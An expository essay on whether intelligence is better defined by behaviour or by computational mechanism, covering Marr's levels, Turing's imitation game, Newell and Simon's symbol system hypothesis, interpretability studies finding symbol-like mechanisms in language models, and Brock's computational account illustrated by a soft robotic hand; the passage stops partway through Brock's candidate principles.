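# Defining Intelligence by Its Computational Mechanisms Rather Than by Its Behaviour

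## What it means to define intelligence by behaviour or by mechanism

Two computer programs can give the same answer to every question but compute it in different ways. A behavioural definition makes intelligence depend only on what a system does or would do, so the two programs are equally intelligent. A mechanism definition makes intelligence depend on the kind of computation that produces the behaviour, so it can rank one program above the other. The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence that an animal or a machine is intelligent. A full enough account of its behaviour is sufficient under a behavioural definition, but a mechanism definition may also require examining how it computes.

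Two programs can sort a list by different methods and give the same answer. Given the list 5, 2, 8, 1, a mergesort program splits it into halves, sorts each half (2, 5 and 1, 8), and combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. A quicksort program picks one number, say 5, moves the smaller numbers to its left and the larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side the same way. Both produce 1, 2, 5, 8, and their answers match for every other list of numbers too.

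Few people would think this difference in method has anything to do with intelligence. But another program might try every possible ordering of the list until it finds one that ascends. It also gives the right answer, but ten different numbers have 3,628,800 orderings, and many people will think this method is stupid. A defender of behavioural definitions can reply that the time a program takes is part of its behaviour, so the programs do not behave alike after all. Even with sorting, then, whether one program seems more intelligent than another depends on what one counts as behaviour and which differences of method one thinks important.

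### Function, algorithm and implementation

The usual vocabulary for such comparisons comes from *Understanding Complex Information-Processing Systems*, in which the vision scientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels of describing a device. His example was a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because the rules that shoppers expect of a bill (the order of the goods makes no difference, a refund cancels a purchase, and so on) together define addition. The middle level covers the notation and steps the register uses to add. The bottom level covers the physical device that carries out those steps.

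| Marr's level | In the sorting example | Definitions that sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Function computed | Any list goes in, the same numbers come out in ascending order | Behavioural definitions |
| Representation and algorithm | Mergesort or quicksort | Mechanism definitions |
| Physical implementation | A laptop's chip, or a clerk with numbered cards | Definitions that demand a particular material, such as neurons |

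The fit is not perfect, since Marr's top level includes the purpose of a computation as well as its inputs and outputs, but it is close enough to classify most of the positions in the debate. The roboticist Oliver Brock proposes that intelligence is a particular class of computations, a definition that belongs at Marr's middle level. Some other definitions include requirements for both behaviour and the algorithm.

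*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks computing the same function as the weakest form of equivalence between programs, since infinitely many algorithms share any given function. Using the same algorithm is a stronger form of equivalence, but it is much harder to define. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) uses sorting as its example. Several programs implement mergesort, several others implement quicksort, and people treat the small differences within each group as unimportant. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no single equivalence relation captures this intuitive idea of sameness, and that whether two algorithms count as the same can depend on what one wants them for. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) therefore studies many such relations instead of looking for the right one.

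Defining intelligence by mechanism is awkward because the definition has to settle how much detail a description of the mechanism includes. If the description is too detailed, the definition might admit only systems that copy the human brain step by step. If it is coarse enough, every system with the right outputs fits, and the definition becomes behavioural.

Defenders of mechanism definitions can still use behaviour as evidence. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways at the limits of their performance. For example, a quicksort program that always picks the first number as its pivot slows down badly on a long list that is already in order, while a mergesort program does not. Marr himself relied on experiments with human perception to conclude that his first algorithm for matching the images from two eyes was not the one the brain uses. Defenders of both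 kinds of definition can therefore run the same tests, but they disagree about whether the performance is intelligence itself or a sign of the mechanism that intelligence consists in.

Marr's bottom level concerns the substrate, the physical material in which a computation runs. Thomas Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024) calls a cognitive kind multiply realisable if it has, or could have, more than one relevantly different physical realiser. Memory may be an example. The hippocampus gives humans memory, structures called mushroom bodies give it to bees, and silicon chips might one day provide it too. Writers on Marr's levels, for example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, also apply the term to a function that several algorithms can compute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, critics at first disputed what follows from the claim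 that minds are multiply realisable, and have more recently attacked the claim itself.

A mechanism definition need not tie intelligence to one substrate. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), describes two versions of an AND gate, a component that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. One consists of switches and an electromagnet. In the other, a cat strains hard enough to open a gate only when it sees two mice. Block says behaviourism is true of such basic parts, meaning that two gates count as computationally equivalent if their inputs and outputs match, however they work. He denies that this carries over to larger devices built from them. Two machines that multiply decimal numbers may give identical answers through different computations, because one works in decimal throughout while the other converts to binary and back.

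### Turing's imitation game

The best-known behavioural proposal is the imitation game from the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The questions can be about almost anything. One of his examples asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing may not have planted that error, but he did expect a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

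Turing thought it was right that the typed messages hide the players' bodies, and therefore their substrate. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the nineteenth century but never completed, was to be wholly mechanical, and Turing inferred that the use of electricity in both computers and nervous systems "cannot be of theoretical importance". He also set consciousness aside, granting that there is a mystery about it but doubting that anyone has to solve it before answering his question about machines. The debate over intelligence can set it aside too.

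Block reads Turing's imitation game as a definition, under which a thing is intelligent if and only if it can pass. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), finds no textual evidence for this reading. Turing wrote of a "criterion", and he allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine would think and still lose the game, so thinking cannot simply be success in it. Turing was blunter in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with three other scholars, where he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking." Diane Proudfoot quotes this passage against the definitional reading in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

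Block accepts that Turing retreated to a sufficient condition, under which anything that passes the test is intelligent, though some intelligent things may fail it. Interpreters still disagree about how strong that condition is. A definition has to hold in every conceivable case, as "bachelors are unmarried" does. Copeland takes Turing to have claimed only that, in the actual world, anything that plays the imitation game well thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* attributes to him a still weaker claim, that conversation like ours gives us good grounds to suppose that something has intelligence like ours. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also records an "inductive" reading, on which success is evidence that the machine imitates, or even duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking brain. If duplication is required, the game would be a behavioural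 test for a mechanism.

Turing's text favours Copeland. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed to replace it, which he could do without defining the words in it. Other people did base definitions on the imitation game, but the merit of those definitions does not depend on what Turing intended.

### What a system does, would do and could do

Behavioural definitions differ over which facts about behaviour they use. The crudest uses only actual behaviour, so a system counts as intelligent if it passes a test it is actually given. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), objects that this treats the test as an infallible measuring instrument. A lucky pass would make a system intelligent, and a failure for some irrelevant reason would make it unintelligent. Similarly, a program that sorts lists of up to fifty numbers but scrambles longer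 ones would have a perfect record until someone gave it a longer list.

A disposition is what a system would do if it received certain inputs, whether or not it ever receives them. Block represents it as a possibly infinite set of conditionals of the form "if this input occurs, this output follows." The program that breaks down at fifty-one numbers has a different set from the mergesort program, even if nobody ever runs either of them on a long list. A dispositional definition therefore covers more than an observer could write down. It can also cover more than a computer could check, since, as *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* points out, no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs agree on infinitely many inputs.

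An intelligent system may not be disposed to act intelligently. A person may be paralysed, or a machine's programming may lead it to believe that acting intelligently is against its interest. Block therefore suggests that the behaviourist replace dispositions with capacities, which are specified by conditionals that include the system's internal state as well as its input. If the system is in a given internal state and receives a given input, it produces a given output. The paralysed person has the capacity to answer sensibly because they would do so if their muscles worked.

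The added conditions refer to internal states, but only to specify when a capacity will show itself, such as when the fuses are intact or the motivation is present. They leave open what kind of processing must produce the answer. A strict behaviourist might still complain that any mention of internal states concedes too much. Block makes the concession on purpose because he thinks he can refute even the capacity version, with an imagined machine that finds each reply in a stored list of all sensible conversations.

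### Three jobs for a definition

The force of such an argument depends on the definition's purpose. Some definitions are meant to capture the ordinary concept, so they should match what competent speakers would say about every case, including imaginary ones. Others are meant to identify an underlying kind. Block illustrates the difference with water. Any English speaker can define the word as the colourless, odourless, tasteless liquid in lakes and oceans, but chemists had to discover that water is H2O. He adds that intelligence is probably a functional kind, like a mousetrap or a gene, and not a structural kind like water. Researchers studying a functional kind look for the role it plays and need not find a single material it is made of, much as Mendelian geneticists studied what genes do without describing their molecules.

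A definition may also serve as a measure. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants a definition that allows fair comparisons between people and AI systems. Chen doubts that intelligence has an underlying nature to discover, as gold does, and borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who proposed replacing vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Since there may be no fact that makes a replacement right or wrong, Carnap judged each by how satisfactory it was, based on its similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Defining intelligence as one's time over 100 metres would be exact but too unlike the everyday concept. A measure also needs degrees, but Block's 1981 paper uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, and explicitly not what makes one person more intelligent than another.

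Block's stored-conversation machine counts against a behavioural analysis of the concept of intelligence, but much less against a behavioural test used as a practical measure. Block concedes that the machine is physically impossible, because its list of conversations would be too vast to exist. But if "intelligent" just meant "able to pass the test", an unintelligent machine that passed would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, even in a universe with different physical laws. The physical impossibility matters more if the test is only meant to measure machines that people can build, and Copeland defends Turing's criterion on these grounds.

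A test of intelligence can fail without discrediting the behavioural definition behind it. At a competition in Boston in 1991, five of ten judges mistook a version of ELIZA for a human. ELIZA is a simple program that picks out key words and returns stock replies. This result is evidence against using short conversations with inexperienced judges to measure intelligence, but not against defining intelligence in terms of the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. ELIZA lacks that capacity, and it garbled its reply when one judge ended a sentence with "aren't you?".

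Claims about the underlying kind require yet another kind of evidence. If researchers found that every intelligent animal relies on one sort of computation, that would support defining intelligence by mechanism, roughly as chemistry supported defining water as H2O. It would not show that speakers had meant that computation all along. Nobody can yet identify the computations in an octopus's brain, which is a serious drawback for a measure of intelligence. It is not an objection to a claim about the underlying kind, because water was H2O long before anyone could test for it.

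## Symbolic AI and the first account of intelligence by mechanism

Early AI researchers had a definite view about which computations produce intelligence. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the printed version of their Turing Award lecture, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that intelligent systems work by manipulating symbols. They had spent two decades writing programs that did this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* credits one of them, the Logic Theorist, with proving 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

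### Symbols, expressions and processes

A symbol, in Newell and Simon's sense, is a physical pattern, such as an arrangement of charges in a computer's memory. An expression is made of symbols that are physically related in some way, such as by being next to each other. A physical symbol system contains a collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them.

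Symbols must also be able to designate things. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a memory address designates the list stored there, because a program with the address can read or change the list. Some expressions designate processes, and the system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process, as a computer does when it runs a stored program. Among other requirements, a symbol must be able to designate any expression, and expressions must last until some process changes or deletes them.

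"Physical" in this definition means only that the system obeys the laws of physics and that engineers could build it. The definition does not mention neurons or silicon. Newell and Simon point out that general-purpose computers already come close to fitting it.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis makes two claims about general intelligence. One is that symbols are necessary for it, so anything generally intelligent will turn out, when someone analyses it, to be a physical symbol system. The other is that symbols are sufficient, in the sense that engineers could organise any large enough symbol system so that it behaved with general intelligence. This does not mean that every symbol system is intelligent. A computer that only runs the payroll manipulates symbols, but nobody has organised it to do anything intelligent with them.

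### Heuristic search

Newell and Simon's second hypothesis is that symbol systems solve problems by search, generating and modifying expressions until one passes a test for solutions. They take a problem to consist of this test and a generator of candidates. A chess player can easily test for checkmate, but no known generator produces only winning moves, so the system has to search.

Blind search soon becomes impractical. If each expression leads to B new ones, a search D steps deep must examine about B^D expressions, so ten options at each of six steps produce a million. Heuristic search uses information about the problem to choose what to try next. In means-ends analysis, for example, the program compares the current expression with the goal and picks an operation that reduces the difference.

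Newell and Simon illustrate this with the equation AX + B = CX + D (for example, 5X + 3 = 2X + 15). A crude generator could try one number after another for X until the two sides matched, but Newell and Simon would not call that intelligent. Means-ends analysis works from the form of the solution, "X = some number", and uses only operations that leave the solution unchanged.

| Current equation | Difference from the desired form | Operation |
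|---|---|---|
| 5X + 3 = 2X + 15 | There is a 2X on the right | Subtract 2X from both sides |
| 3X + 3 = 15 | There is an extra 3 on the left | Subtract 3 from both sides |
| 3X = 12 | X has a coefficient of 3 | Divide both sides by 3 |
| X = 4 | None | Stop |

The search never branches here, because each difference points to one operation, but in most problems it does. The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon developed with Cliff Shaw from about 1957, used the same technique on logic exercises and puzzles. Its users supplied the operations and a table of the differences that each could reduce. If an operation did not yet fit the current expression, GPS set up a subgoal of changing the expression until it did.

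Newell and Simon also wanted to know whether people solve problems this way. They asked people to think aloud while working on logic exercises and transcribed what they said into a record called a protocol. GPS produced a comparable record, called a trace, of the goals it set up and the operations it tried. Newell and Simon compared the protocol and the trace step by step to see whether the person and the program pursued the same subgoals and tried the same operations in the same order.

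This tests mechanism much better than counting correct answers does, but it has limits. Newell and Simon report that many of the ideas behind GPS came from analysing such protocols, so a match with new protocols is stronger evidence than a match with the ones they had already analysed. People also cannot describe what they do too quickly or automatically to notice.

### Why the hypothesis is not a definition

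The physical symbol system hypothesis explains general intelligence by a mechanism, symbol manipulation, but Newell and Simon identify general intelligence by behaviour. They require a system to have the same scope of action as a human, meaning that in any real situation it can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its environment's demands, within some limits of speed and complexity. They call intelligent action "a form of behavior we can recognize by its effects", whether or not a human performs it.

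Newell and Simon compare the physical symbol system hypothesis to the germ theory of disease. Doctors could recognise cholera by its symptoms long before anyone knew that a bacterium caused it, which is why finding the bacterium was a discovery. If "intelligent" simply meant "manipulates symbols in the right way", the claim that intelligence requires symbols would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. Newell and Simon insist that the hypothesis could be false. The analogy is imperfect because, as they note, diseases without germs do not refute germ theory, but a single generally intelligent system without symbols would refute the claim that symbols are necessary.

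The hypothesis could still become a definition if the evidence for it became strong enough, as happened with water and H2O. Brock proposes a definition and presents it as a return to the roots of AI.

Newell and Simon come closer to a mechanism definition when they discuss search. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, cover the remaining 62? One could try every arrangement, or one could notice that the missing corners are the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour. Both methods give the answer "no", but Newell and Simon would give a system that found the colour argument "high marks for intelligence". A behaviourist could again count speed as behaviour, but Newell and Simon care that the second system is faster because it makes better use of the problem's structure.

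The two standards can rank chess players very differently. Newell and Simon wrote that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while some programs of the 1970s explored a million or more. They thought brute-force search was an unpromising route to good chess, although nothing in theory ruled it out. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov while examining around 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue was the better player by results, but Kasparov was far ahead in how little search he needed.

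### Robots, skills and early networks

The evidence that symbols are necessary was always weaker than the evidence that they are useful. Newell and Simon relied on their success in modelling human problem solving and on the absence of sufficiently specific rival theories. Several critics thought there were alternatives.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that symbolic programs succeeded largely because their designers had done the hard part for them. A programmer who gives a machine a description of blocks on a table has already decided what counts as a block and which of its features matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly contrasts traditional AI, which gave machines isolated high-level abilities in restricted "microworlds", with Brooks's "behavior-based" AI, which aimed at coordinated low-level abilities in the real world. Brooks built robots from layers that each connected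 sensing to action. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, another make it wander, and another send it towards distant places. The robots had no central store of symbols describing the room. Brooks thought a robot could use the world itself as its model by sensing it again whenever it needed to.

Brooks's robots are good evidence that a machine can cope with a changing environment without a central symbolic model. They are weaker evidence against Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which concerned intelligence of human scope, because Brooks was aiming at what he called "insect level intelligence".

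The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the symbolic account of human intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that skilled people mostly do not follow rules, even unconsciously. A strong chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, and only then starts to calculate. Dreyfus thought that this ability depends on having a body, needs and a familiar situation, and that nobody could fully describe it as facts and rules. He also warned against confusing a description of behaviour with its cause. Just as equations describe how the planets move without the planets solving them, a symbolic program might predict what a person does even if the person's brain works in some other way.

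Connectionists offered a rival mechanism. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives suitable outputs. The network represents information as vectors, long lists of numbers with no obvious symbols among them.

The best-known reply came from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this ability automatically because it builds both sentences from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time did not guarantee it, so they were not good models of the mind. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues recount in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that critics replied that specialised networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed,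 and that people are often less systematic. For a long time the networks' performance favoured Fodor and Pylyshyn, because even networks trained on perfectly systematic data often failed to generalise systematically.

### What the success of neural networks shows

Neural networks now lead in language, mathematics and programming, the areas where symbols once seemed most indispensable. One reading is that intelligence does not require symbols. Griffiths and colleagues defend a more careful claim, that certain abilities no longer show that the human mind works by manipulating symbols. People had inferred that it does from abilities such as combining familiar ideas in new ways and learning from few examples, but neural networks now have similar abilities. For instance, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training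 data shared.

This removes an argument for the necessity claim but doesn't supply a counterexample, because the networks might contain symbols that nobody designed. Griffiths and colleagues leave that possibility open. They suggest that symbolic systems belong at the top of Marr's three levels, as descriptions of the problem a mind or network has to solve. Networks learn from text, code and mathematics, which all follow symbolic rules, so they could approximate those rules without using symbols themselves. Dreyfus made a similar point about the planets.

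The competing reading is that successful networks have come to implement symbols. The two camps overlap, since Taylor Webb and Thomas McCoy, who wrote *Whither symbols* with three others, also worked on the main studies that support this reading.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple pattern task to look for symbols in language models. The model is given two examples made from random tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and has to complete "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". For the pattern ABB, it would be "ixe". Because the tokens are random, the model cannot rely on having seen them together before. Llama-3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, was right 95% of the time.

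The researchers concentrated on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found three kinds, which work in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, turn each token into a variable such as A or B, based on which other tokens it matches.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the sequence of variables in the examples to predict the next variable.
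- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that the predicted variable stands for in the current problem.

To test whether the heads play these roles, Yang and colleagues ran the model on an ABA problem and an ABB problem, then copied internal activity from one run into the other. They arranged the problems so that the last token of each example was the same in both runs and only its role differed. Copying the activity at that position still pushed the model towards the other rule's answer, so the activity must have carried information about the role. They also trained a decoder to identify the rule from the heads' outputs, and it was more than 98% accurate on tokens it had not been trained on. When they disabled the heads they had identified, the probability of a correct answer quickly fell to zero. In the control conditions, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to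 produce the same effect.

Across 13 models from four families, every model that did well on the task had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared when models solved analogies between letter strings and between words. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks may acquire abstract reasoning only by developing their own form of symbol processing, which would prove Fodor and Pylyshyn partly right.

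However, the symbols are not fully abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still carry some information about the particular tokens. It therefore remains unclear whether the models implement symbolic processes or only approximate them. Yang and colleagues observe that human reasoning also depends on what the problem is about, so people may use approximate symbols too.

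In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel later traced the three stages in three model families and found that they already work before a model does the task well. When Wessel copied activity between runs with different numbers of examples, accuracy with only one example rose from 17% to 88%. Another version of the abstract reports the same figures but has "Compositional" instead of "Symbolic" in the title, which suggests that the name for this mechanism is unsettled.

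McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied how networks represent structure. Simply adding up the vectors for the words in a sentence loses their order. If "cats" were 2 and "dogs" were 5, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would both come to 7 (leaving out the verb). One solution is to multiply each word by a vector for its role before adding. If the subject role is [1, 0] and the object role is [0, 1], the sentences become [2, 5] and [5, 2], which differ. The general formula is

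E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here each fᵢ is the vector for a word or other element, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the total, which can hide the structure from someone looking at the numbers.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. They then replaced the model's representations of the input with the formula's output. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task. Formulas that ignored the order of the elements did much worse, so the method does not work with just any structure. They could also edit a representation so that the model behaved as if an adjective had moved from the subject of a sentence to the object. Across 31 types of edit,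 the model responded as intended about 90% of the time.

These results are strong evidence for something like Newell and Simon's expressions. They are weaker evidence for the processes that a physical symbol system also needs, because McCoy and colleagues do not try to explain how the networks produce these representations. The tasks also come from areas that people have long described with symbols, so the findings may not extend to everything a language model does. Findings can also depend heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues found no robust abstraction heads in GPT-2, but McCoy and colleagues found symbolic structure in how its largest version encodes lists and sentences.

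*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky et al., 2025) shows how to compile programs written in a general symbolic language into a type of transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. This proves that such networks can process symbols, but not that they learn to do so through training.

Li and Webb (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, 2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB task. They measured how often swapping the internal representation of role A for that of role B made a network give the other rule's answer. With a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, the swap worked nearly every time. With 100 tokens, it worked only 5% of the time, even though the networks had reached 95% accuracy. These networks apparently relied on simple token statistics. After much more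 training, they developed symbolic mechanisms as well.

The two solutions can behave differently outside the training conditions. In another experiment, Li and Webb trained networks on tokens that each appeared only as A or only as B, then tested them with these roles reversed. Networks with a small vocabulary did almost perfectly on problems like those in training but failed the reversed ones, while networks with a large vocabulary passed both. Someone who defines intelligence by behaviour can therefore say that the networks were disposed to behave differently all along.

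Li and Webb only partly reproduced the mechanism that Yang and colleagues had found. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. The transformers applied the rule by rotating the internal representations of the two candidate tokens so that the right one was where the output layer could use it. Even a plain network without attention heads passed the swapping test every time, and nobody yet knows how it represents the roles.

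The claim that intelligence requires symbols has therefore held up better than the success of neural networks first suggested, at least for abstract patterns and structured language. But the small networks show that a system can do well on such a task, within limits, before it has any detectable symbols. Neither result settles whether every generally intelligent system would be a physical symbol system.

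### The risk of specifying the wrong mechanism

Someone in 1976 might have defined intelligence as the manipulation of explicit symbol structures, like those in GPS. By that definition, a modern language model would not be intelligent, however many theorems it proved, because an inspection would find only vectors. If McCoy and colleagues are right, that conclusion would be mistaken about what the model contains. The definition would be wrong if symbols turn out to be unnecessary for intelligence. In either case, it could exclude an intelligent system.

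The claim that intelligence requires symbols is safer as a hypothesis than as a definition, because an intelligent system without symbols would count against the hypothesis. The definition would just exclude the system, and nobody could discover the error without an independent way of recognising intelligence. Newell and Simon used behaviour to recognise it. A defender of the definition can reply that the excluded system only seems intelligent, as fool's gold only seems to be gold, but needs a reason other than the missing mechanism.

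Making the definition more detailed increases the risk. A definition that required all three of Yang and colleagues' types of head would exclude Li and Webb's transformers, which apply the same rules by rotation. Making it less detailed can include too much. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system*, considered counting any signal in a computer as a symbol, including the zeros and ones in its memory. The hypothesis then amounts to little more than the claim that intelligence can run on a digital computer. Every language model satisfies that condition, but so does ordinary software such as a payroll program.

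## The proposal that intelligence is a particular class of computations

*Intelligence as Computation* (Brock, 2024) proposes that intelligence is some class of computations and leaves researchers to find out which, to avoid specifying the wrong mechanism. Brock shares the symbolic tradition's focus on mechanism, but he counts far more than symbol manipulation as computation, including the way a soft finger bends around a cube.

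### Too many intelligences

Researchers who build intelligent machines write about physical, embodied, morphological, mechanical, neural and computational intelligence, among others. Brock thinks these names do not mark real divisions. "Physical intelligence" refers to abilities built into an agent's body, such as sensing, memory and control, but a processor chip is also physical. "Embodied intelligence" requires a body, but all intelligence needs something physical to run on. "Morphological intelligence" comes from a body's shape and materials, but a chip's abilities also depend on how its materials are arranged. Brock complains that some people use such terms as marketing, and cites a publication with "embodied" and "intelligence" in its title but neither word in its text.

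Brock blames the confusion on a remnant of dualism, the doctrine that the mind is non-physical. Few scientists still believe that, but many assign some functions to the brain and others to the body. Brock argues that almost no function that matters for intelligent behaviour belongs to the brain or the body alone. The retina starts processing an image before the rest of the brain receives it. Even memory depends on other parts of the body to filter what the senses take in, because storing all of it would be infeasible.

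Some of these complaints are only about words. A researcher who says "physical intelligence" usually means the contribution of everything outside the nervous system, and Brock accepts that the brain is a physiologically separate system. His more substantial point is that the brain computes with signals between neurons, while a hand or a foot computes with springiness, friction and leverage. He therefore wants to classify the parts of an agent by how they compute instead of where they are.

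### What Brock counts as computation

Brock needs a notion of computation that covers both brain and body, so that he can treat them alike. He starts from pancomputationalism, the view that every physical process is a computation, and narrows it to the processes that contribute to an agent's behaviour. This excludes gas clouds in a distant galaxy, which make no difference to what a robot does, but includes a foot that adapts to uneven ground, because the foot implicitly computes a good posture. The result of a computation need not represent a number or a symbol, and it need not be predictable.

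Other researchers use the word "computation" more strictly. A centrifugal governor is a set of spinning weights that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, which partly closes the valve and slows the engine. Müller and Hoffmann (2017), in *What Is Morphological Computation?*, deny that the governor is a computer, even though a computer could do its job. They think bodies usually make control or perception easier without computing anything. Brock finds it implausible that the same function should count as computation in one device and not in the other. This reply is not decisive, because two devices can do the same job by different kinds of process, as a candle and an electric lamp do when they light a room. Readers who side with Müller and Hoffmann can still follow most of Brock's proposal if they read "physical process" where he writes "computation".

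Brock sorts computations into six paradigms. Each exploits different physics and suits different problems.

| Paradigm | What it uses | What it is good at | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Fast electronic switches | Symbols, arithmetic, storage | Limited parallelism; the program must represent uncertainty explicitly |
| Analog | Continuous quantities, such as voltages | Systems that change continuously | Imprecise, tedious to program |
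| Quantum | Quantum states and entanglement | Search | Not yet generally usable |
| Mechanical | Mostly rigid structures and joints | Physical contact with the world | Vague design rules, programs hard to change |
| Morphological | Mostly soft, compliant materials | Physical contact, with errors that correct themselves | As for mechanical, and hard to design together with the controller |
| Neural | Neurons, biological or artificial | Finding patterns in data | Needs much data and energy |

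Brock thinks all six can probably compute the same functions in principle, but their efficiency differs enormously in practice. For example, factoring very large numbers is intractable for digital computers, but a quantum computer could do it efficiently. Planning how to move an object between obstacles is also very hard in the general case, yet animals routinely solve everyday versions of it. Brock is therefore more interested in which useful problems a paradigm can solve efficiently than in what it can eventually compute.

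The paradigms overlap. Brock describes mechanical computation as a form of analog computation and says morphological computation could be a subtype of mechanical computation. The neural paradigm covers both brains and artificial networks, which usually run on digital chips. The number of paradigms in a system therefore depends partly on how one counts them.

In this view, intelligence is the set of computations that have certain properties, which research has yet to identify. Brock's account still includes behaviour, however. He suggests using "cognition" for the algorithms and representations inside an agent, and "intelligence" for how these computations produce behaviour that solves problems and achieves goals. He also writes that achieving goals robustly in varied conditions seems to be a prerequisite for intelligence, a requirement that a definition based only on mechanism would not include.

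### The soft robotic hand

Brock's clearest example comes from his laboratory at TU Berlin. The RBO Hand 3 is a robotic hand with soft silicone fingers that bend as air fills them. In *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation*, Bhatt, Sieler and colleagues (2022) wanted the hand to turn a cube by 90 degrees and then move it back to its starting position. They watched their own hands do this, then used the sliders of a music mixing board to adjust the air in the robot's 16 actuators until it did something similar. They saved 13 of the settings.

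To repeat the movement, a computer plays these settings back in order, moving smoothly from one to the next. It uses no model of the hand or the cube and no sensor data, so it cannot detect whether the cube is still there. The same settings worked on seven objects, including cubes of several sizes, a cuboid and a cylinder, although Bhatt and colleagues had expected the playback to fail. They also worked both when the sequence took 0.8 seconds and when it took more than a minute. In one run, the hand turned a Rubik's cube 140 times before the cube slipped out.

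To find out why, Bhatt and colleagues tracked a wooden cube with motion-capture cameras through 33 successful runs. The cube's starting position varied by up to 4.5 centimetres in one direction, but its paths soon converged. First the little finger rises and keeps the cube near the middle of the hand. Next the thumb and ring finger clamp it from opposite sides. The ring finger then curls while the thumb uncurls, which spins the cube fast, and the same two fingers block it from turning too far. Finally the thumb straightens the cube by pushing it against the ring finger. Most of these steps reduce the number of positions the cube could be in, as a funnel guides a marble to the same hole wherever it lands.

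Brock divides the task between two paradigms. Digital computation supplies the sequence of air settings, and mechanical computation determines the contact points, the forces and the exact path of the cube, which are extremely hard to model. In another test, the hand twisted a wooden ring between finger and thumb, and the ring kept turning long after the air settings had stopped changing.

OpenAI had earlier trained a five-fingered robotic hand to manipulate a cube by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. *Preliminary and previous work*, from Science of Intelligence (SCIoI), a Berlin research cluster that Brock helped to found, reports that learned controllers of this kind need hundreds of years of simulated experience. The comparison makes the soft hand look somewhat better than it is, because people had already found its settings by watching the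 cube and correcting the fingers. The soft hand also fails with spheres and pyramids, with objects that are too large, too small or too heavy, and with cubes that start in the wrong place.

The experiment is good evidence that a well-designed body can do work that a controller would otherwise have to do. It does not settle whether that work is computation. Bhatt and colleagues, who include Brock, call the hand's response "morphological computation" and, a paragraph later, call the approach "computation-free". The experiment also does not show that the hand is intelligent. The hand plays back a fixed sequence, as a music box does, and few people would call a music box intelligent even if it kept playing in tune when shaken.

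### Three candidate principles

Brock offers three guesses about the properties that make a computation intelligent. The first is that it uses several paradigms at once, as every known animal does. SCIoI's *Multiple computational paradigms* illustrates this with human grasping. The brain identifies the object and brings the hand close to it. The soft fingers then settle around the object without the brain working out where each one should go.

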